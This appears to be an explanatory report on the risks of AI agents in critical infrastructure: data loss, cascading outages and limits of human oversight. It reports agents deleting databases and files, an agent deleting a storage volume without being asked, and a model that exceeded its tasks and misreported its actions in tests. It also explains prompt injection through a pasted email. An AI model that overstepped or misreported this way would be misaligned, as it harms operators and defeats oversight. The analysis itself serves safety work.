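Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The count also can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of tasks that agents completed safely, but it does suggest that the cases described here are not isolated.

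### Backups that fail with the original

If an agent deletes data, operators should be able to restore it from a backup, so the service stops only until they do. How well this works depends on where the backup is, how old it is and who can delete it. If the electricity company keeps its backups on the same storage as the dispatch database, one command may delete both. Separate storage doesn't help much if the agent's credential also works there.

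In the Reddit case, the developer used Git, software that records earlier versions of files. Git kept these versions alongside the files, so the deletion destroyed them too. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover their contents. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes, and that it accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered them from Dropbox, an outside service that held its own copies.

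A surviving backup may still be incomplete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and that the backups restored only part of the data. Suppose the electricity company copies its dispatch database every night at two, and the agent deletes the original at five in the afternoon. The restored version is 15 hours out of date. It shows faults that crews have already repaired and omits those customers reported during the day. Worse, it may list a line as in service when a crew switched it off at noon and is still working on it. Control room staff would have to contact every crew before relying on the record.

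### Text that the agent takes as an instruction

To diagnose a fault, an agent has to read material its operator did not write, such as tickets, logs, emails and old manuals. An LLM receives this material and the operator's instructions together as text. Developers can mark which parts are instructions and train the model to treat the rest as information, but training does not guarantee that the model will always tell them apart correctly.

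Suppose a dispatcher pastes an old email from the software supplier into the ticket about the slow screen, and the email includes the sentence "Clear the archive table before restarting." The supplier wrote this for an earlier version of the software, in which the archive table held nothing important. An agent may take the sentence as part of its task and delete records that the company now needs. An attacker who could submit a ticket might plant a similar sentence deliberately. Security engineers call this prompt injection, and the altered work order in Rafy's grid example is a case of it. In both the accident and the attack, someone without permission to delete the records has influenced an agent that has it.

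In the nearest documented case, according to Amazon, one of its engineers followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was one of four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week in March 2026, and Amazon says it was the only one that involved an AI tool. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of the four kept shoppers from checking out, viewing their accounts and seeing prices for six hours. Amazon has not said which incident involved the tool, so it may not have been the six-hour one.

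The wider role of AI in these outages is disputed. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times report on a briefing note for an internal meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg reports that Amazon deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions of the note. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that the newspaper had corrected some of its initial claims.

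These accounts could also both be true, because they cover different periods. The draft note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year, while Amazon's statement covers a few outages within about a week. AI-assisted changes could have contributed to several earlier incidents and to only one of the recent ones. The deletion from the note doesn't settle this, because Amazon may have removed the line either because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

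Amazon is less persuasive when it calls the cause of the wiki incident "unrelated to AI". By Amazon's own account, the engineer acted on bad advice from an AI tool. The company blames systems that let a user error have a broader impact than it should have, which explains why the damage spread but not why the engineer made the error. The wiki page was out of date, and the advice could affect the live system only if a person acted on it. An agent with authority to act would have had no person to question the advice, although the engineer in this case did not catch the mistake.

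### Agents that exceed their assignment

An agent may also understand its task correctly but do more than anyone authorised. In April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, an agent ran into an obstacle and, without being asked, deleted a storage volume at Railway, a cloud hosting company. The volume held a company's entire database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Developers have begun to treat this tendency as a reason to withhold a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions, and that in some tests it failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet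 the bar" on either point.

Inaccurate reports from an agent are a particular problem in system administration. Baude and the developer on Reddit learned what they had lost because the agent told them. If an agent deletes a table from the dispatch database but reports that it only restarted the database, the administrators may spend hours looking for a fault in the wrong place. They would need a log that the agent doesn't write and can't change.

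The decision is evidence about how one model behaved in its developer's tests, and no infrastructure operator had used that model. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI presumably considers the new model reliable enough for office work, but an electricity company would need its own evidence before giving the model access to a dispatch server.

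### Why a service can stop with its equipment intact

When the electricity company's dispatch database disappears, its lines and transformers are unharmed, but the control room no longer has a reliable list of the lines that crews are working on. Switching on the wrong line could kill someone, so the safe course is to leave off any line that crews might be working on until they confirm where they are. Customers stay without power in the meantime, even if the repairs are already finished.

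Other services depend on records in similar ways. A railway with working trains and tracks still needs records of which drivers are rested and qualified for a route, and a train may have to stay in the depot if nobody can show that it has passed its inspection. A company that loses its billing system can usually send its bills late, but customers with prepaid electricity meters may lose power if they cannot buy credit before theirs runs out, unless the supplier suspends disconnections.

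An AWS outage in December 2021 showed this dependence, though no AI agent was involved. Fortune (2021) reports Amazon's explanation that an automated program, designed to make its network more reliable, caused a large number of systems to behave unexpectedly. The resulting surge of network activity kept customers from reaching some cloud services. The outage also affected robot vacuum cleaners, ticket sales and Disney's amusement parks. The vacuums had their own motors and batteries but relied on remote computers. None of these is critical infrastructure, but a utility that keeps its dispatch or maintenance records in the cloud has the same kind of dependence.

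The harm depends heavily on how long the system is down and how well people can work without it. Suppose a storm causes 40 faults an hour. The electricity company can assign crews to 60 an hour with the dispatch system, but only 25 with telephones and paper, so the backlog grows by 15 an hour while the system is down. If the system is down for 13 hours, as Cost Explorer reportedly was, 195 faults are waiting when it returns. If the storm continues, the dispatchers can then reduce the backlog by 20 an hour, so they need almost ten more hours to catch up.

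## How a local error spreads into a wide outage

When the electricity company lost its dispatch system, only its own customers waited longer for power. A mistake can cause a wide outage if it overloads neighbouring equipment, damages data or software that several systems share, or sets off automatic systems that react to one another. A wide outage can also happen when many agents make the same choice at once. Engineers call it a cascade when one failure overloads other components or gives them wrong information, causing them to fail too. No one has shown that an AI agent was involved in the large outages described below, so they are evidence of how failures spread but not of how often agents would start them.

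### Overload passed to neighbours

In the town with two power lines, losing one line could overload the other. A larger network has more routes for the load, but also more components that can fail in turn. Suppose four identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 70 MW each. If one disconnects, the other three carry about 93 MW each, so the network satisfies the single-failure rule. If two disconnect together, which the rule doesn't cover, the remaining two have to carry 140 MW each, and their protection equipment soon disconnects them as well.

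Messages can overload a computer network in a similar way. Equipment that fails to connect usually tries again, so a fault can both divert existing traffic and create more.

### The air traffic stoppage of 13 November 2026

On 13 November 2026, a flood of messages stopped nearly all flight departures in the United States for more than four hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs air traffic over a telecommunications network that its contractor, L3Harris, owns and operates. The network carries radio and radar signals to 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. That afternoon an L3Harris technician was replacing a copper connection with fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, which involved installing a new device.

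The network began to receive about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The FAA found that this destabilised older equipment and disrupted communications and radar feeds at 17 of the 22 centres, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Modern equipment could probably handle that rate, which is only 200 to 250 attempts a second. But The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) reports that the new devices were replacing routers made in 2001, which the FAA said should have been retired in 2006.

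IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* reports Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's account that activating the El Dorado device caused equipment hundreds of miles away, at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, to start flooding the network too. L3Harris had replaced the Amarillo equipment three weeks earlier. Blocking both sites stabilised the network, and technicians then disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices.

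Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. The FAA stopped departures as a precaution because controllers could not rely on the signals. The stop extended the disruption to airports whose own equipment was working. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports more than 18,000 cancelled flights over three days and more than 1.5 million affected passengers.

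L3Harris, the FAA and the device's manufacturer have each explained the flood differently. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent upgrade from copper to fibre, and said it had asked the manufacturer to change the software.

Juniper Networks, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), made the device. HPE says the device did what the installer had configured it to do. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, said the device was a platform that connects older circuits to newer networks, not a router. He also said that a multicasting feature, which sends one message to many recipients, was switched on unnecessarily. On 1 December HPE said it had received no request to change its software.

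The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee the same day that the preliminary cause was a bad installation and an improper configuration. The technician had tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. When he returned on 13 November, he did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, and the fault prevented the device from configuring itself properly. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes Bedford as saying the technician "ultimately forced it through". Forcing the installation set off a flood of messages over the backup copper line.

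These explanations could all be partly true. A device can follow its settings exactly and still send messages that another router cannot handle, and a damaged line could have exposed the problem. The parties disagree mainly about who is responsible, and each has a stake in the answer. L3Harris and HPE both lost market value, and the FAA's parent department is seeking $50 billion from Congress to modernise air traffic control. The faulty fibre line alone doesn't explain why the equipment in Amarillo was also involved, or why at least 68 earlier installations of the device had caused no trouble, a figure WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress* attributes to officials.

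In early December, preliminary findings pointed to possible problems with equipment testing, installation procedures, monitoring and L3Harris's response. On 2 December Duffy asked for an independent investigation of the company's management of the network and an audit of the FAA's oversight. He also accused L3Harris of withholding network logs, but the company said FAA officials had been able to see them at its headquarters since 14 November.

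IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact believed "SI", or superintelligence, could be responsible for a series of outages that month. An anonymous contact's belief is very weak evidence, and Mullin described the incidents as unrelated and said he was 98% certain they were not cyberattacks.

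The FAA had also extended an AI system called SMART to the airspace of all 22 centres three days before the stoppage. According to AP's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, officials and the system's developer, Air Space Intelligence, deny that it was connected to the stoppage. They have an interest in denying it, but the technical evidence supports them. SMART recommends ways to route traffic around weather and congestion, and people decide whether to follow its recommendations. Blocking two sites stabilised the network, as one would expect if the fault lay in the equipment there.

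An agent that installs network equipment could still repeat the technician's mistake. If its task is to connect a device, it may try to work around each failed attempt instead of recognizing it as a sign of a damaged line. It could also make the same change at dozens of sites before anyone traced the flood to its source.

### Shared data and software

A backup is most useful when it fails independently of the system it replaces. Suppose a main system and its backup are each down on one day in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will be down on about one day in a million. But if a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared fault, which engineers call a common cause, both will be down on about one day in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

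An error in one database at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led to a nationwide outage in January 2023, with no AI involved. The database belonged to the system that pilots check before takeoff for hazards such as closed runways. The Hill's *FAA identifies contractor involved in outage that cause nationwide ground stop* reports that contractors accidentally deleted files while synchronising the live database with its backup. The backup then read the same damaged data, so it could not take over. The FAA suspended domestic departures for a few hours, though the aircraft and runways were still usable.

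A backup that copies every change immediately doesn't fall behind as the electricity company's nightly backup did, but it would also copy an agent's mistaken deletion. An operator may therefore need both a current copy and older copies that the live system can't alter.

Separate equipment can also share a weakness. In September 2025, an outage that didn't involve AI stopped flights at two Dallas airports for about five hours. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that, according to an American Airlines executive, two cut fibre-optic cables affected both the primary and secondary data paths. The FAA said L3Harris had failed to ensure that the redundancies worked.

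AI agents add another component that systems can share. A faulty update to Purecontrol's aeration software could affect many French wastewater plants on the same day, whereas a mistake in one plant's thresholds usually affected only that plant. The plants can still return to threshold control, which should limit the harm if somebody notices the fault.

Infrastructure companies may depend on the same language model without knowing it. For example, a power company and a water company may buy agents that use the same model from different suppliers. If a new version misreads a common type of alarm, both companies could make the same mistake. A company that uses one agent to check another has a similar problem if the two share a model, because the checker may misread the alarm too.

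### Automatic systems that react to one another

Automatic systems can also cause an outage when each follows its own rules correctly. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a case that involved no AI agent, the October 2025 outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, software looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the addresses of available machines. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of these addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They work independently so that updates can continue if one copy fails. Late on 19 October, they interacted in the following way:

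1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, but then ran into long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor resumed and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was by then out of date.
4. The faster Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deletes very old plans, and this removed the plan that had just gone live.

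DynamoDB's domain name no longer resolved to any addresses. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

AWS engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. AWS keeps a lease, a temporary registration, for each of its physical servers, and renewing a lease requires DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. When the database returned, the management system tried to renew so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The engineers had no established procedure for it, and eventually ended it by limiting new work and restarting some of the management system's machines.

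The delay created a backlog of network settings for newly started servers. Automatic health checks tested some of these servers before their settings arrived and wrongly removed them from service, then restored them when a later check succeeded. Repeatedly removing and restoring servers overloaded the health-check system and triggered a safeguard that automatically moved traffic away from whole zones, which took more working capacity out of service. Customers' applications had connection errors where the remaining capacity was too small for the load. Engineers fixed this by switching off the safeguard.

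Agents that share a physical system could interact in the same way. Suppose the town's two power lines both need maintenance and a different agent handles each. Each agent checks that the other line is in service, spends a minute preparing, and disconnects its own line. Each check was correct when it was made, but the town can no longer import any power. The longer an agent reasons between checking and acting, the more time another agent has to change the situation.

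### Many agents making the same choice

An action that is harmless when one device takes it can become dangerous when many take it at once. On an alternating-current grid, the generators turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency, which is 50 Hz in Europe. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the missing energy comes at first from the generators' motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

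Suppose an optimiser controls 100,000 electric-car chargers of 7 kW each and switches them all on when the price drops. This adds 0.7 GW to a 30 GW grid. The frequency initially falls at the rate

df/dt = ΔP·f/(2HS).

ΔP is the sudden shortfall in power, f is the frequency and S is the size of the grid. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the energy stored in the rotating machines could supply the whole grid. With an H of 4 seconds, the machines store 120 gigajoules. The formula includes a 2 because this energy is proportional to the square of the machines' speed, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it.

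The frequency falls at 0.7 × 50/(2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.15 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it reaches 49.5 Hz in roughly 3.4 seconds, before anyone in a control room could work out what had happened.

On a healthy grid, some power stations and batteries act as fast reserves. They measure the frequency themselves and automatically increase their output as it falls. If they make up the 0.7 GW at a steady rate over five seconds, the frequency stops falling at about 49.6 Hz. If they take ten seconds, it reaches about 49.3 Hz. Slower reserves then bring it back towards 50 Hz over the following minutes, which frees the fast reserves for the next disturbance. If the frequency falls further, relays begin to disconnect groups of customers to save the rest of the grid. In much of Europe, this starts at around 49 Hz.

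One fleet of chargers would be unlikely to cause a blackout by itself. But suppose the grid has 1 GW of fast reserves, and three companies' charging software responds to the same price by switching on a total of 300,000 chargers, which adds 2.1 GW of demand. The frequency would start to fall at about 0.44 Hz per second, and the reserves could cover less than half the shortfall, so the relays would probably have to disconnect customers. Each company could have tested its own chargers without finding a problem.

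Staggering the start of 100,000 chargers over ten minutes would add only a little over 1 MW of demand each second, which power stations could follow much more easily. An objective based only on price includes no incentive to stagger the starts, so the optimiser's developer would have to add one.

### RAND's simulation of a grid with many AI operators

A RAND study, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), examined a related problem, in which the performance of a simulated grid slipped as more of its operators gained AI. The study adapted an existing game-theory model. Some players generate power, while others, called load aggregators, decide how much power to consume on their customers' behalf. Each player tries to improve its own result, but all are penalized when total generation and consumption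 don't match.

At each step, the simulation picks one operator at random to reconsider its decision. The operator chooses an action *a* with probability proportional to exp(*T*·*u*(*a*)), where *u*(*a*) is its payoff from that action and a higher *T* makes it favour the best option more strongly. It usually makes a good choice but occasionally a bad one.

Tapia and colleagues represented AI by giving some operators an advantage, without using an actual AI system. They tested four advantages separately: a wider choice of actions, more frequent decisions, more reliable communications, and a greater tendency to pick the best option. Operators without the wider choice could make only small changes to their current output or consumption. They gave each advantage to one, three, six, ten or twelve operators of each type, and ran every setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

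Only the wider choice of actions caused the slip. In the model, the best score for the whole grid is near zero. With one AI operator of each type, the grid approached this score slowly. With three of each, it reached the score quickly and stayed fairly stable. With six or more of each, the grid improved even faster at first, but a growing number of runs then fell towards a much lower score. In the team's reconstruction of the original model, that score was about −4.5 million, and no run that settled there recovered.

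The collapse happened because the occasional bad choice was so large. An operator with AI could drastically change its output or consumption, and the others often could not compensate. When the team restricted the AI operators to small changes as well, the results stabilized at about −970,000, much worse than the average of about −16,000 with three unrestricted AI operators of each type. Restricting AI operators can therefore prevent a collapse but lose some of the benefit of AI.

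In its popular article on the work, RAND says operators without AI "struggled to make sense" of the unexpected moves. This goes beyond the model, which does not represent understanding and simply prevents those operators from making large changes. The slip found in the model also appeared in the reconstruction of the original model, where every operator had the full range of actions and none was labeled as AI. The result therefore seems to be about large, unrestricted moves in general.

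The working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and the team could not fully reproduce the results of the model it had adapted. The simulation doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading failures, and its score can't be converted directly into hours of lost supply. Only one operator moves at a time, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when many chargers start together. Still, the paper gives some reason to limit how much any one agent can change a system. After its outage, AWS similarly decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer could remove.

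### The case that AI contains failures faster

AI might also stop failures from spreading. RAND reports that grid operators have started to use it to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and that such systems respond much faster than people can. AI could also prevent some cascades from starting by identifying equipment that needs repair before it fails.

Faster diagnosis would probably have shortened both the 2025 and 2026 outages. AWS engineers took 50 minutes to identify DNS as the source of the problem, and more than two and a half hours to switch off the harmful automatic transfer after their monitoring detected the failing health checks. On the FAA's network, software that compared traffic from every site might have picked out El Dorado and Amarillo within minutes. However, RAND gives no figures for how much time AI has saved in practice.

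How much an LLM agent can help depends on how quickly the failure develops. It would be too late to help with the chargers, because Grid-Agent took almost six seconds on average even with its fastest model, and the frequency could reach 49.5 Hz in 3.4 seconds. Simple relays and automatic reserves have to handle those first seconds. An agent can help more in a failure that lasts for minutes or hours, when engineers are searching through logs for a cause.

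Speed is less useful if the diagnosis is wrong. AWS's automatic transfer acted quickly on misleading health checks and removed working equipment. If an agent had blocked the wrong sites on the FAA's network, controllers could have lost radar feeds that were still reliable. This is a good reason to use AI to find the source of a failure, where a mistake wastes some time, before allowing it to disconnect anything.

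The agent also has to keep working during the outage. AWS engineers had to restore some of their internal tools before continuing the recovery. An agent that ran in the same cloud region, or reached the equipment through the same overloaded network, might have stopped working when the engineers needed it.

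## Human approval and supervision

A person who spots an agent's mistake early enough can stop it from spreading. Operators can require a person to approve each action (human in the loop) or have a person supervise the agent while it acts by itself (human on the loop).

Suppose the town with two power lines is importing 110 MW, and an agent decides to disconnect one line for maintenance. The other line, rated at 100 MW, would have to carry all 110 MW.

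| | Approval | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The proposed command, usually with the agent's reason for it | The state of the lines after the command has gone out |
| How long they have | Until the maintenance is due to start | Until the other line disconnects |
| What they can change | They can refuse the command or perhaps edit it | They can reconnect the line or take control from the agent |
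| What happens if they do nothing | Both lines stay in service | The town may lose its imports |

A distracted operator does less damage under approval than under supervision, because an unanswered request only delays the maintenance. This advantage disappears in an emergency, such as when one of two power lines has failed and an unanswered request to cut imports leaves the other overloaded. A system could instead carry out each request unless someone objects within a set time. Its screen might look the same as under approval, but an absent operator would offer no more protection than under supervision.

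### Four oversight modes

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) add two more modes in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. In full automation, the AI acts without routine human involvement, but within fixed safety limits and with a fallback. They would use it for tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds. With a human in command, people set the goals, the safety limits and the conditions for escalation, and the AI works only within them. This mode is for disasters and other crises that involve political or ethical choices. They assign predictive maintenance and steady operation to supervision, but require approval for restoring or reconfiguring a service, because an error there could do major harm.

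They also match the modes to sectors:

| Sector | Routine work | Serious decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Supervision or approval | Human in command during large outages |
| Transport | Supervision | Approval or human in command |
| Water, wastewater and digital infrastructure | Supervision | Approval where safety or continuity of service is at stake |
| Health and hospital logistics | Approval | Human in command for strategic or ethical choices |
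| Food and agriculture | Supervision | Approval where safety, the environment or supply is at stake |
| Space and other harsh environments | Full automation or supervision | Human in command for the choice of mission |

These assignments are for robots, drones and autonomous vehicles, not agents in a control room, and they are based on reasoning about risk rather than experiments. Sharma and Pursiainen expect one system to switch between modes or use several at once.

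The general criteria for choosing between human approval and supervision can conflict. K-water's dosing software does steady, routine work that suits supervision, but a serious chlorine error could make people ill, which is a reason to require approval. The software recalculates the dose every one to five minutes, so approving each new dose could require between 288 and 1,440 requests a day.

CISA and its partners lean towards approval. Their December 2025 guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency (delay). It also urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Safety is a good reason to require approval, but latency is not, because waiting for a person adds more delay. Latency is a better reason to keep an agent out of fast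 control altogether.

Where AI updates the control logic, the agencies suggest involving a person when the process crosses a safety threshold, when another sensor's reading is concerning, or when the plant changes state. This would produce far fewer approval requests than asking about every action.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Overseeing machines was difficult long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined process plants and aircraft in which automatic systems did the normal work and a person had to take over when something went wrong. Designers who thought people were unreliable tried to remove them from the system, but left them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate.

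Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its work. The computer decides faster and considers more factors, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable.

People are also poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

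Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's experiments. It is about automation that followed fixed rules, which is easier to check than an LLM agent.

### Too little time

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of European grid, rail and air traffic operators, describes a simple way to calculate how long a grid operator has to decide. The latest time to decide is the deadline for fixing a problem minus the time the fix needs to work.

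Suppose one of the town's lines fails while the town is importing 110 MW. If the remaining line can carry that load for only ten minutes, and local power stations need six minutes to replace the excess, someone has to decide within four minutes. If the agent takes one minute to prepare its request, the person has three minutes to notice it, understand it and answer.

Three minutes may be enough for someone who has been following the grid all morning, but it is very little for someone who must first work out what the system is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

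The timing of a request also matters. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* measured operators' mental load during training and at work. One operator's load was quite high during a shift handover and substantially lower in normal operation. The study had very few participants, but a request that arrives during a handover could easily get less attention than it needs.

Some failures happen too fast for a person to approve a response. For example, 100,000 car chargers could pull the grid's frequency down to 49.5 Hz in 3.4 seconds. Bainbridge argues that failures this fast need a reliable automatic response. She says engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

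### Over-trust in automated advice

Even with enough time to review a recommendation, people may accept a bad one because a machine made it. Psychologists call this automation bias. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research showing that it can happen even when a person formally has the final say.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, made decisions about tutoring, either with AI suggestions in various forms or with none. When participants saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the Prolific participants 75.5%. Some of these mistakes would have happened anyway, but participants without AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions. Tutoring is very different from running a power grid, but the result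 suggests that professional experience reduces over-trust in AI without removing it.

Pilots are a closer comparison. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose an airport for a diverted flight, some with AI support that highlighted possible problems in red. Many found the red hard to ignore, even when it marked runway braking conditions they did not consider critical. A warning can therefore influence experienced people who disagree with it.

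The same study shows why agreeing with an AI does not prove that people trust it too much. In one scenario the AI favoured Casablanca, but so did almost all the pilots who had no AI support. AI advice may also help people consider more options. In another scenario, some pilots who saw no recommendations chose Berlin without discussing Hanover in depth.

Experiments on over-trust usually need far more errors than a working agent would make. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical decisions, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three deliberately wrong ones. This provided enough errors to study without making participants distrust the system. An operator would probably withdraw a grid agent that was wrong a quarter of the time, so such experiments provide little evidence of how well people catch errors that appear once in 200 requests.

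Too little trust also causes problems. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### Habitual approval

A reviewer who has seen many harmless requests may start to approve new ones without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless.

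Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

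The testers were not working on their own projects, so an engineer responsible for a live water system might be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The decline during a session looks like fatigue, but it could partly reflect differences between testers, since those who clicked fastest may have reached 50 requests sooner.

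Data from ordinary use showed a similar result. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

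Frequent requests can also lead people to remove the approval step. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. An infrastructure operator can prevent this by letting only managers change the setting, but staff who cannot switch the requests off may approve them without reading them.

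### Lost skill and awareness

Skills fade when people stop using them. Bainbridge describes how experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring the process may become an inexperienced one, and will probably have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely. The first people to supervise an automated plant usually learned by running it manually, but their successors may never do so.

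CISA and its partners share this concern, and they list maintaining human training among the benefits of keeping a person in the loop. Approving requests probably preserves less skill than this suggests because, as Bainbridge points out, people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in working out the answer.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose an air pipe in a wastewater plant starts to leak. The agent runs the blower faster to hold the oxygen at 2 milligrams per litre, so the reading looks normal for weeks. Once the blower reaches full speed, the oxygen level falls and triggers an alarm, and the supervisor has to find a fault that began weeks earlier.

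An operator's actions may show when they are losing track of what is happening. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) studied 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. There were four groups of 23. The first had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had a system that filtered out unimportant alarms, the third had the filter and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these and AI advice.

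Each participant faced three simulated failures. In the hardest, they had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating while many alarms went off. The simulator recorded how quickly they reacted, how many procedures and plant diagrams they opened, and how they handled the alarms. Amazu and colleagues found that some of these measurements helped predict whether a person would respond successfully. A real plant could collect similar data without attaching sensors to its staff. However, staff on a night shift may behave differently from students in a short exercise.

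### One reviewer and 400 actions a day

Suppose an agent at the electricity company proposes 400 actions a day, of which two (0.5%) are harmful. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful actions lets through 0.2 a day, or about one every five days. If fatigue or over-trust lowers the catch rate to 60%, the reviewer lets through 0.8 a day, four times as many, even though the agent is no worse.

A person who reviews 400 actions in an eight-hour shift without breaks has 72 seconds for each. If two of the actions are harmful, a reviewer who approved all 400 unread would be right 99.5% of the time, so for most of the day there would be no sign that the reviewer had stopped checking. A careful reviewer who refuses 90% of harmful actions but also 5% of harmless ones would make about 20 mistaken refusals a day and an average of 1.8 correct ones. Colleagues waiting for repairs may then press for faster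 approval.

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers look at the same display, because they tend to miss the same things. If each catches 90% of the harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%, or one every 50 days. But if half of the harmful actions that one reviewer misses look safe on the display, no one who relies on it could catch them, and the second reviewer can help only with the other half.

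| Harmful actions let through per day | Each reviewer catches 90% | Each reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Two reviewers with independent mistakes | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Two reviewers with the same display | 0.11 | 0.50 |

With the same display, the second careful reviewer cuts the number of harmful actions by about half instead of nine-tenths.

Anthropic's experiment suggests how much the mistakes of two checks can overlap in practice. Human testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only six (about 5%) of the 116 that the automatic check missed. The commands that were hard for the software to catch seem to have been hard for people too. The experiment did not test pairs of human reviewers, whose mistakes might overlap more or less.

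### Making oversight more effective

Some critics would drop human approval for fast agents. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, a security director in the aerospace and defence industry, argues that a person who reviews an agent working at machine speed becomes a rubber stamp. He would have people supervise the agent's rules and limits instead of its individual actions. This addresses the number of requests but not Bainbridge's problem of keeping people attentive, and Tidwell offers no measurements. Mussi and colleagues favour human oversight but acknowledge that how far it is feasible is an open question.

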